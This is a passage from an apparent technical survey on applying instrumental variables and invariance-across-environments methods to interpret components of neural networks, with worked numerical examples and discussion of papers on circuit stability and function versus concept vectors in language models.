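The same reasoning applies to some retraining experiments. Sabry and Belz's repeated snippets could serve as an instrument for the strength of induction heads, but relevance is in doubt because the snippets may not have changed that strength in the largest models. Exclusion is also in doubt because the snippets displaced natural text, and losing that text may have affected the output in other ways. HAPAX training is a poor instrument for copying because it also taught the model to avoid repeats.

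### Existing uses inside artificial networks

The closest published work to this problem uses instruments on hidden layers for other purposes. Kim and colleagues studied image classifiers and adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to fool a classifier. Their instrument is the resulting change in a middle layer's activations. They use it to find features that still support the right answer on the altered images, and then to train more robust classifiers. The earlier *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) used an instrument for a classifier's input, with a similar purpose.

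Kim and colleagues argue that their instrument is reasonable because little can be inferred about the prediction from the change in activations without the original activations. This does not establish independence, because an attacker chooses the alteration to suit a particular image and classifier. The alteration may well depend on the same properties of the image that affect the prediction. The method may still improve robustness, but it's a weak basis for claims about what a component does.

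*OrthoFormer* (Luo, 2026) builds instruments into a transformer's design, using the network's state several steps earlier in a sequence as an instrument for its recent state. Hidden influences that persist over time affect both states, so the instrument is only approximately independent of them. If a fraction ρ of the hidden influence carries over at each step, a gap of *k* steps leaves a bias proportional to ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.5, ρᵏ is 0.25 for a gap of two steps and about 0.016 for six. But an older state predicts the recent one less well. In Luo's experiments, the first-stage F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, fell about tenfold for every two extra steps.

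Luo tested the design only on simple artificial data. The design is a way of building a network and doesn't test what the parts of an existing one represent. In an ordinary trained transformer, the earlier and later states are computed from the same text, so much of the confounding from that text would affect the earlier states too.

Two other papers sound similar but address different problems. *Data-faithful Feature Attribution* (Sun, Xia and Liu, 2024) uses instruments to train a model whose reliance on each input feature reflects that feature's role in producing the data. The confounders it deals with are in the world rather than in the network. *Transformers Handle Endogeneity in In-Context Linear Regression* (2024) is about transformers that can carry out two-stage least squares on data in their prompt.

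### When the component is one direction among many

*Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (Lin, Lan and Syrgkanis, 2025) also studies causes outside the network, such as a patient's path through a hospital. Researchers often compress a complicated cause into a few numbers before using an instrument. If the instrument also moves something that the compression left out, it has another route to the outcome, and exclusion fails. The same problem applies to directions in a layer.

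Suppose a layer has two units and its output is h₁ + 2h₂. A researcher wants to estimate the effect of h₁ on the output, which is 1. The researcher adds noise *Z* to h₁, but the method also adds 0.5*Z* to h₂. The output then changes by *Z* + 2 × 0.5*Z* = 2*Z*, so the estimate is 2 instead of 1. Independent noise in each unit would avoid this error.

Lin and colleagues' proposed solution is to use the instruments to choose the compression. In the linear case, they predict the full cause from the instruments and keep the directions along which the instruments change it. In a synthetic example, interventions based on this method improved the outcome, while interventions based on the principal components, which are chosen without regard to the instruments, made it worse. Such a method would find directions along which the added variation affects a network's output, but it wouldn't guarantee that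 any of them corresponds to grammatical number.

### Weak instruments and local effects

A weak instrument gives imprecise estimates even if it meets every condition. In the worked example with 10,000 runs, the typical error of the estimate is about 0.02 for the strong instrument and 0.2 for the weak one. If an instrument is ten times weaker, a researcher needs a hundred times as many runs for the same precision. Stronger noise improves precision, but it also makes the network more likely to reach states it never reaches on ordinary inputs.

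The strength of the noise also changes what the estimate means. If the noise is normally distributed, the estimate equals the output's average slope over the range the noise covers. In the attention example used for attribution patching, the weight σ(s) has a slope of about 0.0025 at *s* = −6. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives an estimate of 0.004, and noise with a standard deviation of 6 gives about 0.04. Moving *s* from −6 to +6 raises the weight by an average of 0.083 per unit, and all four figures are correct because they describe different changes in *s*.

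Effects may also differ between prompts, in which case the estimate is an average that gives more weight to the prompts on which the instrument moves the component furthest. Lepperød and colleagues therefore list a fourth assumption, that the effect is linear or the same in every case, or that the instrument always moves the component in the same direction (monotonicity).

Without this assumption, even the sign can be wrong. Suppose an instrument raises a component by 1 on half the prompts, where its effect on the output is 1 per unit, and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest, where its effect is 3 per unit. The output rises by 1 on the first half and falls by 1.5 on the second. The estimate is

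(1 − 1.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −1

although the component's effect is positive on every prompt. Dropout can easily produce this pattern when a component takes both positive and negative values.

### From an effect to a representation

A valid instrument shows how much a component affects the output, but not what the component represents or even whether the network normally uses it. In Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network, the units hold (*x*, 0, *x*) and have output weights of 0, 2 and 1. Noise *Z* added along the misleading diagonal activates the dormant second unit and moves the output by √2 · *Z*, so the diagonal's estimated effect is √2.

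An ordinary regression on the network's natural activations also gives exactly √2, and the noise meets all three conditions, but the network's own answers never depend on the diagonal. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the related concern that methods for controlling models by adding or patching activations don't address whether the controlling direction is unique.

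Naming the concept is a separate problem. The forum post *your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* asks what well-defined intervention would correspond to the claim that an attention head makes a model truthful. Using an instrument doesn't resolve this, because the researcher has to define *A* and *Y* before estimating anything. Joshi and colleagues add that if every available change affects both sentiment and topic, even a method with a formal proof can't recover sentiment alone.

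Measuring several outcomes for the same noise can give some evidence about what the component represents, as testing several tasks does for an ablation. Each outcome, such as the choice between "is" and "are" or between "will" and "would", gives a separate estimate of the component's effect. Most of this evidence comes from choosing outcomes that distinguish between hypotheses about what the component represents, as with a well-designed patch. The instrument makes the estimated effects trustworthy when the researcher can't set the component directly.

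## Invariance across environments: does the relation hold when conditions change?

Researchers who have neither an intervention nor an instrument may still have data from several environments, such as news articles, novels and computer code. If a component directly affects a network's output, the output should depend on it in the same way in every environment, whereas a mere correlation often changes. The economist Trygve Haavelmo formalised this principle in 1944. Changes elsewhere in a system may alter how often a direct cause takes each value, but not how the outcome responds to that value. The principle assumes that the environment doesn't act on the outcome directly.

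### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this principle into a method for finding the direct causes of an outcome *Y* among a list of candidates. In the linear version, *Y* is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. The weights and the distribution of the noise are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the direct causes. The candidates themselves may have any distribution. The method has four steps:

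1. List every set of candidates, including the empty set.
2. For each set, predict *Y* from it in every environment, and test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors stay the same.
3. Keep the sets that pass.
4. Report only the candidates that appear in every set that passed.

The true set of direct causes should pass, and if it does, the final list can't contain anything outside it. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that every candidate on the list is a direct cause. This holds however many sets the researcher tests, but the list may be incomplete or empty. The number of sets to test also grows quickly, since 20 candidates have over a million subsets.

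The researcher doesn't need to know how the environments differ, but they must differ enough for the method to find all the direct causes. Peters and colleagues prove that it can do so if, for example, each candidate cause is changed on its own in some environment. This condition comes close to requiring the interventions that the method is meant to replace, although nobody has to control them or know which candidate each one affects.

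### A worked example with components

Suppose a network's score for "are" is *Y* = *A* + noise, where *A* is a component with a variance of 1 and the noise also has a variance of 1. Another component, *S*, equals *A* plus noise of its own and has no effect on *Y*. The noise in *S* has a variance of 1 in environment 1 and 4 in environment 2. The average of *A* is 0 in environment 1 and 2 in environment 2. The slope of *Y* on *S* is

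cov(S, Y) / var(S) = 1 / (1 + variance of the noise in S)

| Predictors | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Average of *Y* is 0 | Average of *Y* is 2 | Fails |
| *A* | Slope 1 | Slope 1 | Passes |
| *S* | Slope 0.5 | Slope 0.2 | Fails |
| *A* and *S* | Slopes 1 and 0 | Slopes 1 and 0 | Passes |

Only *A* belongs to both sets that passed, so the method correctly returns *A*. If *A*'s average had not changed between the environments, *Y* would have had the same distribution in both, the empty set would have passed, and the method would have returned nothing.

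If we now add an idle component *B* that is an exact copy of *A* but has an output weight of zero, the sets {*A*} and {*B*} each pass with a slope of 1. They have no member in common, so the method returns nothing. More environments can't help as long as *A* and *B* remain equal. Only an intervention can separate them, because setting *A* to a new value changes *Y* and setting *B* doesn't.

A near copy is almost as troublesome. If *B* equals *A* plus noise with a variance of 0.01, the intercept of the relation between *B* and *Y* shifts by only about 0.02 between environments. A researcher would need roughly 40,000 runs in each environment to have a 50% chance of detecting that shift.

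Components also share causes, which can make the method reject a true cause. In the earlier example of an instrument, *A* = *Z* + *U* and *Y* = *A* + 2*U*, where *U* is a confounder. If the variance of *Z* is 1 in one environment and 4 in another, the slope of *Y* on *A* is 2 in the first and 1.4 in the second, so the method rejects *A* even though it is a cause of *Y*.

Peters and colleagues have a version for this case, in which the environment serves as an instrument. It looks for a number γ that gives *Y* − γ*A* the same distribution in both environments. Here

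Y − γA = (1 − γ)Z + (3 − γ)U

and only γ = 1, the true effect, removes the changing part. An ordinary instrumental variable estimate would fail here, because the environments change only the spread of *A* and not its average. But *U* must have the same distribution in both environments. In a language model, *U* stands for everything else about the input, which usually changes when the text does.

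### Learning an invariant representation

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of candidate predictors, but often nobody knows which neurons or directions to list. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning the predictors instead. In its example, a network learns to tell cows from camels by the background, because most photographs of cows show green pastures. If 80% of the cows in one collection stand in pastures and 90% in another, the link between cows and green differs between the collections, but their link to shape should stay the same.

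Their method looks for a representation of the input such that one classifier, applied to that representation, is the best possible in every environment at once. This is hard to compute directly, so in practice they minimise

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

where Φ is the prediction, Rₑ is its average loss in environment *e*, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The derivative shows whether making the prediction slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the prediction isn't the best one there.

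In the worked example, with the average of *A* now 0 throughout and squared error as the loss, predicting *Y* by *cS* gives a derivative of

−2c(1 − c · var(S))

This is zero at *c* = 0.5 in environment 1 and at *c* = 0.2 in environment 2, so the only prediction from *S* alone that avoids the penalty is always predicting 0. Using *A* as the prediction of *Y* avoids the penalty in both environments and has a lower loss.

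*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains that, for linear models, the method's predictor is guaranteed to stay invariant in new environments if the training environments are diverse enough. A small example shows why diversity matters. Suppose a researcher has recorded two idle components, *S*₁ and *S*₂, each equal to *A* plus noise, but has not recorded *A* itself. The noise variances are 1 and 4 in environment 1, and 4 and 1 in environment 2. Neither component has a stable slope, but their sum has a slope of 2/9 in both environments because the total noise variance is always 5. A third environment in which both variances are 4 would lower the slope to 2/12, showing that the stability was a coincidence.

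Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, object that the method needs at least as many environments as variables, even for a linear model. A layer with 4,096 numbers would then need 4,096 environments. They add that the method has no statistical guarantees, presumably meaning for limited data, since the linear theorem concerns exact averages. They also cite *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) for the criticism that it isn't clearly better than ordinary training. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, cite the same two papers as showing that the method is poorly suited to generalising to new environments when the models are nonlinear.

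Gu and colleagues' own method can work with two environments. It chooses variables from a list of candidates and adds a penalty if the chosen variables can still predict the remaining errors in any environment. This helps if the candidates are neurons or attention heads, but it doesn't find new directions in activation space.

### When the variables are hidden

Even a perfect invariant predictor may not reveal the variables behind it. Bing and colleagues study hidden variables that cause an outcome but that researchers observe only through some transformation. A concept that a network spreads over many neurons would be an example. Given unlimited data and environments that set all the hidden variables to any values, there is a single best predictor, but it can be divided into variables and a mechanism in more than one way.

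For example, if the score for "are" is the sum of two hidden variables, *Z*₁ + *Z*₂, it can be described equally well using two different variables. One is *W*₁ = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂, which determines the score, and the other is *W*₂ = *Z*₁ − *Z*₂, which doesn't affect it. Both accounts make the same predictions in every environment. Requiring the mechanism to be linear barely helps. Bing and colleagues prove that this constrains only one dimension of the hidden variables, so the others can still be stretched or bent.

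*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) reports more encouraging results because it assumes more knowledge: the researcher must know which observations share some hidden property. Everything else also has to vary enough. A learned encoder that keeps the necessary information and preserves the shared property can then recover the shared variables as a block, separate from the rest. The paper shows that 30 earlier results are special cases of this theory.

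To study grammatical number, a researcher could collect pairs of sentences that have the same number but differ in topic, vocabulary and length. If the nouns in each pair were also similar in frequency, the recovered block could mix number with frequency. The shared property doesn't have to cause anything, so the theory helps find where a network encodes number but doesn't establish that the network uses it.

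### Environments for a trained network

Researchers can test whether a component's relation to a concept and its relation to the network's output are invariant. A component that represents grammatical number should track number in every kind of text, and the choice between "is" and "are" should depend on that component in the same way across those texts.

| Environment | What changes | Main difficulty |
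|---|---|---|
| Domain of text | The inputs | Other features that affect the output change too |
| Prompt format | Wording and layout | The format can affect the output by other routes |
| Checkpoint | The weights | Training may have changed how the output depends on the component |
| Random starting point | The weights | Neuron 7 in one network has no natural counterpart in another |

Comparing checkpoints or starting points breaks the principle's main assumption, because new weights can change the mechanism that produces the output. A relation may therefore be causal in each network even if it varies between them. If it holds across them, that is evidence that training reliably produces the same mechanism, which is a claim about training rather than about a single network.

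When the weights are fixed, the whole state of a layer, at every token, determines the output through a fixed calculation, so it predicts the output invariantly by construction. The same is true of the next layer. Invariant causal prediction returns only the components common to every set that predicts the output invariantly, and these two layers share none, so applying it to both would return nothing. The test is therefore informative only about smaller parts of a layer.

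Even smaller parts can pass the test without being used. In the digit-adding network, *h*₁ holds *i* + *j* and *h*₃ holds *k*. On its own, *h*₁ fails the test, because when it equals *v*, the average output is *v* + 4.5 on random digits from 0 to 9 but *v* + 2 if the third digit ranges only from 0 to 4. But the sum *h*₁ + *h*₃ equals the output on every possible input, so the pair passes for any choice of digits, even though both neurons have an output weight of zero.

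### Heads that cause and heads that stay the same

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared heads that encode a concept invariantly with heads that affect the answer. Each prompt gave several examples of a relation, such as "hot → cold, big → small", followed by a new word. The prompts covered seven relations, including opposites and plurals, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English.

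To find the causal heads, they scrambled the examples, patched in each head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The sum of the top heads' outputs is a function vector, the kind of task pattern that Quirke used as a positive control. To find the invariant heads, they compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and checked whether the outputs were most similar for prompts with the same relation, even when the prompts had different formats. The sum of these heads' outputs is a concept vector.

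The table shows how many heads were on both lists. The last column is the number that two random lists of 100 heads would share on average.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 | Top 100 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The strongest heads of the two kinds are clearly different, but the longer lists overlap more than expected by chance, so the two properties are not completely separate.

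The function and concept vectors also had different effects when added to a prompt. In one test, Opiełka and colleagues added a vector for opposites to a prompt that mixed examples of opposites with translations into French. For the word "salty", the function vector from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points in the larger Llama model. The one from French questions mainly raised the probability of fragments of French words, and the one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The concept vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, depending on the format it came from.

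This is good evidence that the function vectors carry the format along with the relation, but weaker evidence that they contain no format-independent code for the relation. Opiełka and colleagues infer the latter because function vectors for the same relation are nearly at right angles across formats. But suppose each vector has a part of length 1 for the format and a part of length 0.3 for the relation, with all the different parts at right angles. Two vectors for the same relation in different formats then have a cosine similarity of only 0.08, even though they share the whole relation part. Two vectors for different relations in the same format have a similarity of 0.92, close to the average of 0.90 that Opiełka and colleagues found within formats. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would test whether the vectors share such a relation part.

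It is also uncertain whether the model uses the invariant heads. When patching between formats, none of the top five invariant heads ever ranked among the five most causal ones. But in two of the six format combinations, the largest effect was only 0.01 or 0.02, so those rankings mean little.

All this patching was denoising, which can miss a head that helps only when the rest of the network is already doing the task. The invariant heads may be such heads, since concept vectors had almost no effect unless the relation was already in the prompt. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads may detect the relation for other heads to carry out, or may be a backup. Ablating them on intact prompts, both alone and after removing the causal heads, would help decide between these explanations. The steering results can't, because the vectors were added at 10 or 15 times their natural size, so the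 results show only that the model can respond to them.

A head's role can also change between training checkpoints. Opiełka and colleagues cite Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt's finding that some induction heads become function-vector heads.

### Do circuits stay the same across inputs?

Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging each connection's effect over many prompts and keeping the connections with the largest effects. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the result depends on the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. Estimates from gradients, as in attribution patching, often varied by more than their average size.

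This variation doesn't show that the output's dependence on the component changes. If *Y* = *A* + noise, a patch that raises *A* by 1 raises *Y* by 1, and a patch that raises *A* by 3 raises *Y* by 3, but the slope is 1 in both cases. Averaging over 100 prompts would also reduce the uncertainty to about 5% of the average effect. Circuits are less stable than these averages because a small change in a connection's score can move it across the cut-off.

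Méloux and colleagues repeatedly searched for circuits using different prompts. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The table gives averages over three models and up to three tasks.

| Change in the prompts | Overlap between circuits | Prompts on which the circuit disagrees with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
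| New sets of similar prompts | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of 25 connections share 18 of them at an overlap of 0.56 and 22 at an overlap of 0.79. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites this work as showing that circuits change markedly under paraphrase, but paraphrasing changed them least in this work. The comparison with resampling isn't quite fair, because each resample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others. The paraphrase test also left out the verb-agreement prompts.

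Many of these circuits are poor explanations to begin with. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, circuits of 16 to 25 connections for verb agreement disagreed with the model on about three quarters of the prompts. Their instability is therefore limited evidence about whether circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour well are also unstable.

The circuit also depended on how the researchers estimated or combined the effects. When they changed these methods, the overlap with a typical circuit fell as low as 0.07 on other tasks in the same model, but never below 0.53 for verb agreement. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap under resampling and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

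### Ruling out a shortcut

Invariance is most useful for rejecting hypotheses. Suppose a component responds to nouns that end in *s*, and that 95% of such nouns are plural in news articles but only 60% are in an optics textbook that often uses the singular noun "lens". The component's relation to grammatical number changes between the two, so a researcher can use recordings alone to reject the claim that it tracks number. If the model's preference for "are" still follows the component in both kinds of text, including after "lens", the model may be using the final *s* as a shortcut for identifying plurals.

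Neuroscientists can apply the same reasoning to people. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, treat different subjects, recording days and tasks as environments. They recommend leaving out each environment in turn, fitting a model on the rest and testing it on the one left out. If the model fails, it may include the wrong variables or lack an important one, or the environment may affect the outcome directly. Success doesn't prove causation, and they give an example of a set of variables that predicts invariantly but isn't the set of direct causes.

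A relation that holds across many varied environments is more likely to hold in the next one, which is useful for a tool that monitors a model. This doesn't show that copying the component's state into another prompt would carry the concept with it, as in Quirke's transfer test, or that the network uses the component at all. Researchers who can intervene can use recordings from several environments to rule out most candidates with little effort, then ablate or patch the rest. If they can only read activations, they can't rule out a component that exactly copies another but that the network doesn't use.
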